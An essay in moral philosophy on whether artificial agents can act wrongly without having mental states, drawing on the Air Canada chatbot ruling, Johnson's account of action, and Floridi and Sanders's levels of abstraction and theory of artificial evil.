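# Attributing wrongdoing to artificial agents without attributing mental states

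## What is normally required before conduct is called wrong

Moral philosophers have usually applied the word "wrong" only to the conduct of beings with minds. A landslide may bury a house, but nobody thinks it acted wrongly. Since about 2000, several philosophers have argued that some computer systems can also act wrongly, and that we can judge their conduct morally without first finding out whether they have beliefs, intentions or feelings. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) presents the best-known version of this view, which it calls "mind-less morality". Critics reply that conduct without a mind behind it is only an event, and that calling it wrong draws attention away from the people who built and deployed the machine.

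### Four judgements about one case

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. A chatbot on the site indicated that customers could buy a ticket, travel, and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. In fact, the airline did not grant the reduction after travel, as another page on the site explained. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and asked for the difference back. The airline refused, although an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words". In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay $650.88 in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees.

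This case allows four different judgements, which ordinary speech tends not to distinguish. The first is that the outcome was bad, because a grieving customer lost several hundred dollars. The second is that the act was wrong, because a customer who asks about fares should not get a false answer. The third is that the agent is to blame, and the fourth is that someone must put the matter right.

Bad outcomes, wrong acts, blame and the duty to put things right do not always occur together. A hailstorm can flatten a crop without anyone acting wrongly, and an attempted fraud is wrong even if nobody loses money. A ticket clerk who reads out a mistaken fare rule from a sheet head office sent that morning has told the customer something the customer ought not to have been told, yet few people would blame the clerk. Parents can fairly be asked to pay for a window their toddler breaks, even if no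 one is at fault.

The tribunal had to decide only some of this. Its member Christopher Rivers asked whether the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, whether it had carelessly made a misleading statement, and whether Moffatt had reasonably relied on that statement and lost money as a result. He answered yes to all three. Air Canada had given him no information about what kind of chatbot it was, and he did not need any to decide the case. The airline also argued that it could not be liable for what its agents, servants or representatives told customers, including the chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity", called the argument "a remarkable submission", and held that the chatbot was part of the website. *Courts to Companies* (2026), from the trade outlet PYMNTS, still treats the ruling as the point at which companies' liability for their chatbots became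 clear. The ruling establishes that the company was careless and had to pay, but Rivers did not have to decide whether the chatbot itself did anything wrong.

The answer depends on the difference between wrong and blameworthy. An act is wrong if it ought not to be done, and its agent is blameworthy if the agent deserves blame for it. In practice, the difference is whether the agent has an excuse. King and Carruthers (2022), in *Responsibility and Consciousness*, note that a lack of awareness generally excuses a person, or at least lessens the blame, even where the harm is the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) gives three conditions that most analyses of responsibility share: the person had some causal control over the outcome, could have known what the action might lead to, and was free to act otherwise. One of its examples, from a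 1990 discussion by Friedman, is a programmer who released an early computer worm as an experiment, and it copied itself far faster than he had expected. Today nobody would accept his surprise as an excuse. Friedman asked whether it was one at the time, when hardly anyone had experience of such programs; the answer affects his blame, but not what he did or the damage it caused.

### Agents, patients and minds

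A moral agent is an entity that can be the source of morally good or bad action, and a moral patient is one that can be the recipient of such action. Healthy adults are both, while a newborn baby is a patient but not yet an agent. In the Air Canada case, Moffatt is clearly a patient, but it is an open question whether the chatbot is an agent in this sense or only a means by which the airline acted.

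Many philosophers require more of a moral agent than this. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, finds that moral agents are usually defined as able to reason, judge and act with reference to right and wrong, expected by others to keep to moral standards, and responsible for what they do. Brey says only adult, rational human beings meet that standard. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, finds that several definitions pick out related but different things, such as having obligations, being answerable to others, or acting competently in moral matters. The thinner definition has the advantage here of leaving open the disputed question of whether an agent must have a mind, whereas a definition that includes responsibility comes close to settling it by stipulation.

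People outside philosophy already apply moral terms to machines. According to *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), research on public attitudes shows that people ascribe moderate moral agency to AI systems but very little moral patiency. One survey it cites found that people place AI further from the centre of their moral concern than apple trees and murderers. *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025) distinguishes functional badness, roughly glitches and errors, from moral badness, which people perceive when a machine breaks a moral norm, whether or not it is a moral agent. These findings don't show that the perceptions are correct, but they do show that people readily call a machine's conduct wrong without having formed a view about whether it has a mind.

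Philosophers in this debate use "mental states" to mean beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings. All of these except some feelings are about something, and philosophers call such states "intentional", a technical term that covers much more than intentions. Brey illustrates their role with a man called John, who drinks some milk. His fear that he is dehydrated and his belief that milk will help explain the drinking, which makes it an action. If John blinks because sand has blown into his eye, the blink is mere behaviour, since the sand explains it and his beliefs do not.

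### The standard account of action

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), sets out the conditions that behaviour typically has to meet, according to contemporary action theory, before it counts as action and so becomes a fit subject for moral evaluation:

1. The agent has an internal mental state, made up of beliefs, desires and other intentional states, one of which must be an intending to act.
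2. There is an outward, embodied event: the agent moves or does something.
3. The internal state causes the outward event.
4. The outward event has an effect.
5. The effect falls on a patient, someone or something that the action can help or harm.

Johnson finds that computers meet conditions 2 to 5 with little difficulty. Changes inside the machine cause changes outside it, such as a new arrangement of pixels on a screen, and these can hurt people. One of her examples is a signal that switches off a life-support machine. The Air Canada chatbot fits this pattern well enough. Some internal process produced a sentence on Moffatt's screen, which led Moffatt to buy the tickets, and the purchase cost Moffatt money.

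Johnson argues that computers fail condition 1 for two reasons. They have no mental states, and even if someone construed their internal states as mental, none of those states would be an intending to act. To show what an intending adds, she compares two men with the same beliefs and desires about Mary. John picks up a gun and shoots her, while Jack sees a gun within reach and does nothing. Since their beliefs and desires can't explain the difference, Johnson concludes that John formed an intending to act and Jack did not. She holds that this intending comes from John's freedom. Without such freedom, she argues, morality makes no more sense than holding someone responsible for a sneeze.

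One objection is that some computers are not deterministic either. Johnson discusses neural networks that learn to behave in ways their programmers did not foresee, and grants that they may be "free" in some sense. She answers that we cannot know whether their indeterminacy resembles human freedom in the respect that matters morally, which she admits is mysterious. This seems too weak to support her conclusion that computers are not and can never be independent moral agents. If nobody can know whether a machine has the right kind of freedom, it follows only that nobody can know whether it is a moral agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers also agree very little about which capacity makes human beings free. Compatibilists, who think a fully determined choice can still be free, would not accept Johnson's test even for John and Jack.

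Still, her account fairly states what most people assume, and it matters at which point the chatbot fails to meet its conditions. The clerk with the faulty sheet satisfies all five. The clerk intended to tell the customer the fare rule, did so, and thereby cost the customer money; no intention to mislead is needed. So the clerk acted, the act can be judged, and ignorance then serves as an excuse. The chatbot needs no excuse because, on this account, it never acted. Since it has no mind, it can be judged neither to have done wrong nor to be to blame, which leaves only a bad outcome and the human conduct that led to it.

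Johnson still considers computers moral entities because, unlike a hillside, they were deliberately designed to respond to certain inputs in certain ways. Her example is a landmine that kills a child years after the battle for which soldiers laid it. Neither the designer nor the soldiers intended that death, but their intentions explain why the field contained a device that would explode when stepped on. Moral evaluation should therefore consider the designer, artifact and user together. She argues that the same applies to a program that learns, since people who release something they do not fully understand are putting others at risk. Her practical worry is that calling the machine an agent in its own right disconnects its behaviour from the people who created and deployed it.

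### Three meanings of "without mental states"

Johnson herself points out that anyone who wants to call a machine's conduct wrong can either accept the standard account and show that machines satisfy it, or reject it and offer another. The choice depends a good deal on what "without mental states" means, and writers on the subject use such phrases for at least three different claims.

It may mean that the machine has no consciousness, so that there is nothing it is like to be the machine and it feels neither pain nor satisfaction. Such a system could still satisfy a good part of condition 1. Semler argues that beliefs, desires and intentions do not require consciousness. In her example, Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country and acts on the belief when she packs her passport for Zurich, but believing it involves no particular feeling. The leading theories of belief do not require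 a feeling either, only an internal representation, a suitable pattern of behaviour, or the right causal links between inputs, other states and outputs. Desires are harder for Semler because some theories define them through pleasure, though wanting a marker in order to write on a whiteboard seems to involve no special sensation. If she is right, a machine's lack of consciousness does not by itself show that it cannot act. Her claim is about what is conceptually possible, so it does not show that any machine does act.

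A stronger claim is that the machine has nothing that even functions as a belief or an intention. This is partly an empirical question, and the evidence has shifted. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested a range of language models on three kinds of problem: whether to screen a patient for kidney disease, who the hidden werewolf is in a party game, and how a social science experiment will turn out. They asked each model 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases per problem. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. From some of the answers they inferred a single number, the model's supposed degree of belief, and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The predictions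 were much less accurate for weaker models. Smolin and Wilder conclude that it is useful to describe highly capable models as holding beliefs.

How much this proves depends on what a belief is. On the interpretationist view, a system has beliefs if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. The result is strong evidence by that standard, though Smolin and Wilder are careful not to say that the standard is right. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, have beliefs and desires on several leading theories, while allowing that they might not on a theory tied closely to the inner workings of human psychology. But *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) holds that these systems lack "unified beliefs or intentions" and would reserve such words for carefully specified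 functional roles, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that AI systems have the intentionality people attribute to them. Much of this disagreement is about how strictly to define these words, so more experiments of the same kind are unlikely to settle it. The experiments also concern only beliefs about yes-or-no facts. They do not test for an intending to act that arises from freedom, so Johnson could accept all their results and keep her conclusion.

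The remaining option is to take no position on whether artificial agents have mental states. Floridi and Sanders hold that a moral agent need not exhibit free will or mental states, and they count it as a merit of their approach that it avoids the question of whether artificial agents have them. They instead define agency by what an observer can see a system do at a chosen level of description. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) is only partly neutral. It credits AI with moral reasoning in a functional sense but leaves open whether full moral agency requires consciousness. The mind-independent accounts of wrongdoing that matter here make no claim about whether a machine has beliefs, intentions or feelings, so experiments like those of Smolin and Wilder can neither support nor refute them.

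We distinguish a person's lie from a slip by what the speaker believed and intended. An account that may not mention belief or intention has to draw its moral distinctions from something else. It is an open question whether such an account has coherent grounds for calling an artificial agent's conduct wrong, or whether "wrong" would then mean only that a machine caused damage. If the conduct can be called wrong, there is the further question of who is responsible for it. In Moffatt's case the airline was, because it had not taken reasonable care over the information on its website. The answer is less clear when the company that trained a system and the company that deployed it were both careful and the harm occurs anyway, a situation philosophers call a responsibility gap.

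## How agency is defined by what can be observed

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* defines agency by what an observer can record about a system, rather than by its beliefs and intentions. Floridi and Sanders think people have never agreed on a definition of "agent" because they describe the same things in different amounts of detail without saying so. They would fix the level of detail first and then ask whether something is an agent. Their precedent is Alan Turing, who specified a setting, a typed conversation through a computer, and asked how well a machine could do in it instead of trying to define intelligence.

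### Levels of abstraction

Floridi and Sanders call their procedure the method of abstraction and introduce it with an overheard conversation about an unnamed object. Anne, a collector and possible buyer, says that it has an anti-theft device, stays in a garage and has had only one owner. Ben, who tinkers in his spare time, says that the engine is not the original one, the paint is recent and the leather is very worn. Carole, an economist, says that the old engine consumed too much, the market value is stable and spare parts are expensive. The object is probably a car, but it could also be a motorcycle or an aeroplane.

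A variable is a placeholder for something unknown or changeable, and a typed variable may hold only a declared kind of data, such as whole numbers or yes-or-no values. An observable is a typed variable with a stated feature that it stands for. For example, a yes-or-no variable that stands for whether the car has an anti-theft device is an observable. A level of abstraction is a finite, non-empty set of observables. Anne's level contains security, storage and ownership history. Ben's contains the condition of the engine, the body and the interior, and Carole's contains running cost, market value and maintenance cost. Each person's resulting description is a model of the car. Their models cannot conflict, because the three sets have no observable in common.

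Delia joins in and pays attention to everything that interests Anne or Ben. Her level is "lower", or more concrete, than Anne's because it includes all of Anne's observables and some others. A higher level therefore leaves out more observables.

The state of a system is the set of values its observables have at a given moment, and a transition is a change from one state to another. A transition is external if it takes input from the surroundings or produces output, and internal if it does neither. The same event can be either, depending on the level of abstraction. If Anne records only a car's speed, its acceleration to 60 miles per hour is an internal transition, because she has recorded no input that prompted it. If she adds the position of the accelerator pedal as an input, the transition becomes external. Leaving out observables can also make a system look unpredictable, because whatever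 determines its next state may be missing from the record.

### The three criteria

Floridi and Sanders begin with a human being called Jan and a very thin description of agency: an agent is a system in an environment that starts a transformation, produces an effect or exerts power. An earthquake meets this description as well as Jan does, so they conclude that it leaves out too much. They add three criteria, each of which a system meets or fails at a given level:

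1. **Interactivity.** The system and its environment can act on each other, so that the system responds to a stimulus by changing state.
2. **Autonomy.** The system can change state without this being a direct response to interaction. In other words, it can perform internal transitions.
3. **Adaptability.** The system's interactions can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

Only the chosen observables count as evidence. If the level consists of what a video camera records in half a minute, a rock meets none of the criteria. Light bounces off it, but the footage doesn't show this as an interaction. Over a much longer period, erosion would become visible and the rock would count as interactive. A company can meet all three criteria at a suitable level. It deals with employees and other firms, initiates changes from within, and revises its strategy based on results.

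Something can count as autonomous simply because the observer has not recorded what causes it to change. One of the examples is a paint whose electrical properties change when the structure beneath it vibrates in a way that may lead to fractures. An observer who records only the electrical properties finds the paint autonomous. If the observer also records the vibrations, Floridi and Sanders count the paint as an agent, because it adapts its state to the vibrations. By their own definition that seems to be interactivity, since adaptability requires a change in the rules and not just in the state. When the observer adds a model of how the paint works, it no longer counts as an agent.

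Floridi and Sanders call an action morally qualifiable if and only if it can cause moral good or evil, and they define a moral agent as an agent capable of such an action. They measure good and evil with a threshold function, which compares the observables with an agreed limit. Their example is a hospital under video surveillance, where two entities, H and W, record a patient's condition, decide how warm the room should be, and change their procedures according to which treatments have worked. H kills the patient and W cures her. One is a human and the other is a machine. They argue that readers who cannot tell which is which should agree that both are moral agents.

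### Menace at three levels

Menace, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine, is the example that best explains adaptability, but it also causes the most trouble. Donald Michie described it in 1961. It learns noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) by playing it. Menace has a matchbox for each of the roughly 300 positions in which it may have to place a nought. Each box contains coloured beads, and each colour stands for a free square. The operator finds the box for the current position, draws a bead at random and puts a nought on the corresponding square.

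After the game, the operator adjusts every box that supplied a move. After a loss, the operator throws away the bead picked from each box. After a draw, the operator puts the bead back with one more of the same colour, and after a win, with three more. Suppose a box holds three red beads and three green. Menace picks red and loses, so the chance of red in that position falls from one half to two fifths. Next time it picks green and wins. The box now contains two red beads and six green, and the chance of red falls to a quarter. After enough games, Menace no longer loses.

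Someone who watches one game records the positions on the board and the result. To this observer, Menace is interactive because it responds to its opponent's moves. Floridi and Sanders also call it autonomous, because the record doesn't determine which free square it will take. But it isn't adaptive, because a single game doesn't show whether its method of choosing ever changes.

Someone who watches a whole tournament can use ordinary statistics to find that Menace's way of choosing has changed since the start, and that its own games caused the change. At this level, Menace meets all three criteria and is an agent.

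A third observer also looks inside the boxes and reads the operator's manual. To this observer, Menace is still interactive and autonomous, but what looked like a new rule is only a change in the number of beads. The instructions for drawing and replacing beads never change. Menace is therefore not adaptive, so it isn't an agent at this level.

Let *g* be the position on the board and *b* the contents of all the boxes. The tournament observer sees only *g* and finds that P(move | *g*), the probability of a move given the position, changes from game to game. The observer who can see inside the boxes knows both *g* and *b*, and finds that P(move | *g*, *b*) never changes. A second fixed rule gives the new *b* from the old one and the record of the game. This observer therefore sees the learning as a change of state instead of a change of rule.

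Any system that learns by a fixed procedure can be described as non-adaptive if whatever the learning alters is counted as part of the state. If human brains obey fixed laws, even partly random ones, then Jan too would count as non-adaptive, given a sufficiently complete record of Jan's brain. Floridi and Sanders seem undecided about such cases. They remark that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria if a system stores its transition rules as part of its internal state and the observer can see them. Menace with its boxes open fits that description, yet they say it is not adaptive.

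### A language model at the same levels

A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of a text. The program usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers set during training.

Suppose an observer records a single conversation with the model. The model is clearly interactive, but its autonomy is less clear because an ordinary chatbot does nothing until somebody writes to it. Menace also waits for its opponent, however, and if unpredictable moves are enough to make it autonomous, unpredictable replies should be enough for the model.

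Adaptability is harder to judge in a conversation with the model than in a single game of noughts and crosses. If a user writes "answer in French from now on", the model will respond differently to every later message. An observer who treats only the latest message as input will conclude that the model's rule has changed and that the model is adaptive. Another observer may treat the whole transcript as the model's state, and will then conclude that the model is not adaptive, because it has applied one rule throughout to a growing text. Both observers see the same text and neither has seen any code, but only the first will count the model as an agent.

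Over many conversations, whether the model counts as an agent depends on how the company runs the service. If every conversation starts afresh and the weights stay fixed, there is no learning to observe. If the service saves notes from earlier conversations and feeds them into later ones, the model may answer the same question differently because of what a user told it last month. It is then an agent in the same way that Menace is over a tournament. Retraining on users' ratings of the replies has a similar effect. Retraining on a newly acquired library does not obviously count, because the definition requires the system's own interactions to change its rules, and here the developer has changed them for other reasons.

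Finally, the observer could record the weights, the code, the saved notes and the training program. The weights and code would then be a fixed rule for turning text into probabilities, the notes would be more text, and retraining would be a fixed procedure for altering the weights, as the manual is for altering the beads. The model would no longer be adaptive, and so would no longer be an agent. The criteria concern what the observer records and don't require the observer to understand it, so it doesn't matter that anyone can count the beads in a matchbox while hardly anyone could predict a reply by reading billions of weights.

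### One model, published and closed

This has the awkward result that two identical chatbots can differ in whether they are moral agents. Suppose two airlines use identical copies of a model that learns from its conversations. One copy comes from a developer that has published the weights and all the code, the other from a company that keeps them secret. Both chatbots give a customer the same false information about fares. If access to the code removes agency, only the secret one can have acted wrongly. And if its owner later publishes everything, it stops being a moral agent, although nothing in the machine has changed.

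The definitions partly answer this. A level is a set of observables that someone chooses, and it need not include everything they could find out. A customer of the first airline can therefore still describe its chatbot by what it writes, even when its weights are public. Both chatbots are then agents at the customer's level but not at the engineer's.

Floridi and Sanders make this answer harder to give, because they make the appropriate level depend on whether users can see the code. Users could inspect early software, they write, so a level that includes the entire program suited it. Companies now keep users from seeing the code of nearly all their products, so the appropriate level for these hides the code, and at that level a program that learns is an agent. They say that the moral accountability of artificial agents became a critical issue only when people began to download programs they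 could not inspect. Taken literally, this means that a program can be a moral agent partly because its code is a trade secret. The objection succeeds against this reasoning, because secrecy is a bad reason for choosing a level.

They also speak of "natural" levels, but this doesn't help, because they say the level at which a learning program is an agent is as natural as the level at which it is not. It is doubtful whether any level is natural, since philosophers put together levels such as half a minute of video or a list of three properties for the sake of an argument.

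One way to avoid the difficulty is to judge whether a program is a moral agent by how it is built. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2008), in *The Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents*, compare the user's view of an artificial agent with the designer's. They suppose that a table controls the agent's behaviour and may be unmodifiable, modifiable or fully modifiable. If the table is unmodifiable, the designer can see that the program differs from a human being. They conclude that such a program is not a moral agent and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. They also hold that the designer keeps strong moral responsibility for a program with a fully modifiable table, even though it is capable of what they write as "learning\*" and "intentionality\*" and meets Floridi and Sanders's conditions.

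This treats the two airlines alike. Every program has a designer's level, whether or not the public has access to it, and the secret model's developers can see everything in it that the public can see in the published one. A model with frozen weights and no memory is roughly a program with an unmodifiable table. A continually retrained model has a modifiable table, although often the company, rather than the model, modifies it.

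Floridi (2008), in *Information Ethics*, agrees with most of this, including the point about designers, but doubts that a program stops being a moral agent once someone finds a level at which its behaviour can be traced to its designer. He argues that, by the same reasoning, humans could also stop being moral agents if neuroscience one day traced our behaviour to its causes.

The reply only partly answers Grodzinsky and colleagues. Neuroscience might uncover the mechanism behind a person's choice, but it would not uncover a designer who had put the mechanism there, and the designer is what matters to them. The reply is a stronger objection to the earlier claim that Menace stops being an agent once the matchboxes are opened. If seeing the mechanism is enough to end Menace's agency, a complete science of the brain would end ours. To avoid that conclusion, Floridi has to say that the level at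 which we see inside the matchboxes is the wrong one for judging agency, and for this he needs a way to tell better levels from worse ones.

### Whose purposes a level serves

Johnson and Miller (2008), in *Un-making artificial moral agents*, deny that Floridi has an independent reason for moving ethics to another level of abstraction. According to Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri (2026), in *A Study and Evaluation of the Mindless Morality Theory*, Johnson and Miller argue that ethics already belongs to a particular level, with its own concepts and standards, and that nobody is entitled to widen or narrow the range of moral concepts just by changing levels. Without an independent reason, they argue, the change begs the question.

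The hospital case is open to this complaint. Readers cannot tell H from W because the camera records nothing about what either of them believed or wanted. According to the standard account, a murderer differs from a faulty machine in having such beliefs and desires. Someone who holds that account will conclude that the camera recorded the wrong things, not that H and W are the same kind of agent.

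Johnson and Miller would also ask how we should conceive of computer systems that behave independently, rather than whether such systems really are moral agents. They regard the meaning of "artificial agent" as still unsettled. If people choose a level for a purpose, we can ask whose purpose it is. A company that rents out a chatbot may prefer a description in which the chatbot acts on its own, while a customer who wants a refund has reason to prefer one that includes the company. Johnson and Miller want the description to include the people who make and use the system, for much the same reason that Johnson wanted designer, artifact and user evaluated together.

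They also accuse Floridi of confusing autonomy within a level of abstraction with being "autonomous writ large". Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri similarly object that he infers that something really is a moral agent from the claim that it meets the three criteria at some level. Describing a self-driving car as a decision-maker does not turn its computations into a mind. A level of abstraction, they argue, is a tool for describing and organising phenomena, and cannot establish what kind of thing something is.

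This charge is only partly fair. Floridi and Sanders state that moral agency depends on a level of abstraction, so they cannot mean that anything is an agent "writ large". But they omit this qualification when they conclude that the class of moral agents must include artificial ones. With it, the conclusion is that some programs are moral agents when described by their outward behaviour. Johnson and Miller could accept this and still deny that the description is suitable for moral judgement.

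Floridi answers them that "autonomous" means self-regulating at the stated level, and that the real issue is whether anyone can propose a better level. He thinks freedom and intentionality are no improvement, since they are more obscure than what they are supposed to explain. He also rejects their suggestion that human convention decides whether a process counts as moral action. He says we cannot settle by agreement whether the rape of a child counts as one. He is surely right, but this makes his position harder to defend. If convention cannot settle what counts as moral action, it cannot settle which level to use either, so he needs another reason for his choice.

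### Whether ranking the levels is enough

Floridi justifies the choice of a level of abstraction by its purpose, comparing levels to tools. A child called Columbus can treat his father's shoes as ships in a game, but this won't help him reach America when he grows up. An architect, an accountant and a historian will describe the same building differently, each with good reason. Whether a tool is right depends on the job, although more than one tool may suit the same job, as a hammer and a shoe may both drive in a nail. Floridi (2013) repeats the argument in *The Ethics of Information* and describes the choice of level as "relational but non-relativistic".

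The ranking is supposed to work in two ways. Observers who share a level can compare their analyses directly. Observers who use different levels can ask which descriptions better meet the requirements of the modelling, such as informativeness, coherence, elegance, explanatory power and consistency with the data. Many levels can therefore be legitimate without all being equally good.

This is enough to answer the charge that anything goes. Once an observer has chosen the tournament level, the results of the games show whether Menace is adaptive, regardless of what the observer wishes. A description can also be useless for the purpose at hand, as in the example of the shoes.

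This does not show that agency is as independent of the observer as Floridi suggests elsewhere. Replying to Brey on a related question, he points out that describing water chemically does not make it only contingently or subjectively H₂O. But a swimmer who describes water as cold and wet does not contradict the chemist, whereas the observers of Menace give opposite answers to the same question, whether it is adaptive. Their answers are compatible only if "adaptive" always means "adaptive as far as these observables show". The same qualification must then apply to "moral agent" and to any verdict of wrongdoing that depends on it.

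The standards for ranking levels also don't favour the ones Floridi needs. An observer with access to the matchboxes can predict everything the tournament observer can, and more accurately, and can also explain why Menace improves. The level that includes the matchboxes is therefore more informative and explains more, and at that level Menace is not an agent. For a language model, elegance might favour a level that leaves out the internals, since a short account of the model's behaviour is easier to use than billions of weights. But it would be strange to count a machine as a moral agent because its full description was too long.

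So the choice of level has to be justified mainly by its purpose. Floridi says that an informational level works well when we want to discuss ethics in a more inclusive and less human-centred way. Johnson and Miller could agree with this, but they dispute his assumption that we should discuss moral agency in that way.

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* contains a better argument, although Floridi and Sanders make little use of it. They say the right level of abstraction has to accommodate human beings, because they are the standard moral agents. This rules out the thin description that fits an earthquake, which would count far too many things as agents. It should also rule out a complete record of a brain or a program, because at that level not even Jan would be adaptive. That leaves the sort of description we ordinarily give of people, which covers what they do over time and how experience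 changes it. If we hold every candidate to that description, the two airlines' chatbots get the same verdict whether or not their weights are published. Floridi and Sanders can therefore answer the objection about published weights, provided they give up the idea that access to the code determines the appropriate level.

The same argument is less helpful against Johnson and Miller, because our ordinary descriptions of people also mention what they intend. Floridi leaves intentions off the list, arguing that nobody has guaranteed access to another agent's mental states. Aboumohammadi Ardakan and Zakeri answer that we have no direct access to other people's pain either, yet we still consider it in moral judgement. Their answer shows that difficulty of access is not enough reason to exclude intentions, but it doesn't show that agency requires them. On this point, the choice of level therefore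 remains as disputed as the standard account.

Fixing the level also makes it more important to know why an agent must be adaptive. Adaptability is part of Floridi and Sanders's substitute for free will, since they say that H and W were not simply following orders or predetermined instructions and could have acted differently. But requiring it has an odd result. The tribunal in Moffatt's case never learned what kind of chatbot Air Canada was using, and Moffatt would have read the same sentence and lost the same money whatever kind it was. Yet a script with fixed answers would not have been an agent and could not have acted wrongly, while a chatbot that learned from its conversations with customers might have been an agent and might have acted wrongly.

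## How damage and thresholds yield a verdict of evil

Meeting the criteria for agency does not make a chatbot's conduct wrong. Anyone who leaves out mental states still has to explain why a false answer about bereavement fares is wrong and a correct one about baggage is not. Floridi and Sanders look at the effect on the patient, the person or thing acted on. In papers from 1999 and 2001 they call an action evil if it can make things worse for its patient. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* uses a different test, under which an agent is good as long as it stays within an agreed limit, and the two tests can give opposite verdicts on the same machine.

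### Evil as damage to a patient

Floridi and Sanders (2001), in *Artificial evil and the foundation of computer ethics*, take their picture of action from object-oriented programming, in which programmers build software from "objects", units that hold data and procedures for responding to messages from other objects. They treat an action as one or more messages from an agent to a patient, and its effect depends partly on the patient's own procedures. For example, a command to delete a file may destroy it on one computer and do nothing on another that protects its files. Floridi and Sanders conclude that evil exists only in damaging actions and damaged objects, not as a substance that passes from agent to patient, though they insist that this makes it no less real.

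They call a message negative if it fails to respect the patient's welfare or damages it. An evil action consists of one or more negative messages that cause a change that damages, or could damage, the patient's welfare severely and unnecessarily. The most severe damage is annihilation. They write "damage" because "harm" suggests a creature with a nervous system, whereas their patients include files and databases.

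Under Floridi and Sanders's definition, every evil action has a source and at least a possible victim, although the source may be hard to identify when many agents contribute. The damage need not occur. Releasing a virus that could wipe a hospital's records is evil even if somebody removes it in time. The definition leaves out the agent's mental states because Floridi and Sanders regard responsibility as a concept about agents and evil as a concept about patients.

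This definition sets a high bar. Moffatt lost several hundred dollars, which was unpleasant but hardly a severe harm, so the chatbot's false answer was probably not evil in this sense. Excluding such cases is not a flaw in itself, since Floridi and Sanders use "evil" for extreme forms of moral wrong. But they also offer "any patient-unfriendly message" as a shorter version of the definition, and that would include a curt email. The longer version is better because the shorter one omits both severity and necessity.

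Necessity matters because serious damage is often justified. A surgeon who amputates a crushed leg does serious damage, but we don't call the operation evil. To know that damage was unnecessary, we have to know its purpose and the alternatives. Later in the paper, Floridi and Sanders restate the condition as serious and "morally unjustified" harm, so applying the definition requires a prior view about what justifies harm.

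### Moral, natural and artificial evil

Philosophers have traditionally divided evil into moral evil, such as war and torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes and disease. Floridi and Sanders describe two cases that fit neither category well. In one, an innocent person dies because traffic delayed the ambulance. In the other, a computerised monitor restarts during an operation because its software is not fully compatible with other programs, and the patient is at greater risk until the monitor is running again.

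To cover such cases, they classify agents by origin and by self-control. An agent is natural if it exists independently of human intervention, and artificial if it depends on people at least to come into existence. It is autonomous if it has some control over its states and actions and pursues its own goals without other agents directly intervening. Otherwise it is heteronomous. Their examples include an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge, and a webbot, which carries out internet tasks such as sorting email.

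| | Natural | Artificial |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | a person, an animal, an extraterrestrial | a robot, an expert system, a webbot, a software virus |
| Heteronomous | a flood, an earthquake | traffic, inflation, pollution |

Moral evil is evil that a responsible, natural and autonomous agent produces, which normally means a human adult. Natural evil comes from heteronomous natural agents such as floods, and also from autonomous ones that are not directly responsible for it, such as a healthy person who spreads a disease without knowing it. Artificial evil comes from any artificial agent, autonomous or not. The death in the ambulance and the danger from the monitor are both artificial evils. (Whether such evil is really just the moral evil of whoever made the machine is a dispute about responsibility.)

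The 2001 classification counts a chatbot with fixed answers as a heteronomous artificial agent, which can be a source of artificial evil just as traffic can. Only the stricter 2004 criteria, which require an agent to be adaptive, produce the odd result that this chatbot could never act wrongly while one that learns from its customers could.

Floridi and Sanders also write that we should not classify an evil by the nature of its agent. Yet their three definitions differ only in the kind of agent. They could reply that the labels are shorthand for a relation among agent, action and patient. Still, a flood, an arsonist and a malfunctioning robot may damage the same house equally badly. Each case is an evil because of the damage, and the label only identifies its source.

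The label can change even when the cause of death stays the same. Floridi and Sanders say that any future death from smallpox would be a moral evil, because people can now prevent it. They think most of the ten plagues of Egypt would also be moral evils today, because they would result from human negligence. The smallpox virus is still a natural agent, so they must be attributing the death to the people who failed to prevent it.

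### Ranking the states of a system

A database cannot tell us when something has made it worse off, as people usually can. Floridi and Sanders (1999) had already proposed a way to judge such cases in *Entropy as Evil in Information Ethics*, which characterises evil actions as those that increase "entropy".

Floridi and Sanders let people rank the possible states of a system from better to worse, and "more entropy" means a worse place in that ranking. The word is misleading because entropy in physics has a fixed definition, which reflects the variety of states a system could be in, and physicists can calculate it whatever they think of those states. Floridi and Sanders say that a fixed definition will not do for computers, since the same change to somebody's files may be an improvement in one situation and an attack in another, and a proper recipient of an email in one setting is an eavesdropper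 in another.

Floridi and Sanders call the result an entropy structure. It consists of a set of states, a relation ≤, and an equivalence relation. *x* ≤ *y* means that state *y* is at least as bad as state *x*. Every state must be at least as bad as itself, and if *z* is at least as bad as *y* and *y* is at least as bad as *x*, then *z* must be at least as bad as *x*. Two states are equivalent if each is at least as bad as the other. The easiest way to rank states is with a level function, λ, which gives every state a number, higher for worse states.

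Floridi and Sanders define an action as evil if it can lead from at least one state to a worse one, and good if it never does. They made the definitions uneven on purpose because they think one bad instance is enough to condemn an action. Their 1999 formula mistakenly counts an action as evil if it can lead to a state at least as bad as the earlier one, so a program that changes nothing is both good and evil. The 2001 paper avoids this by requiring the later state to be worse.

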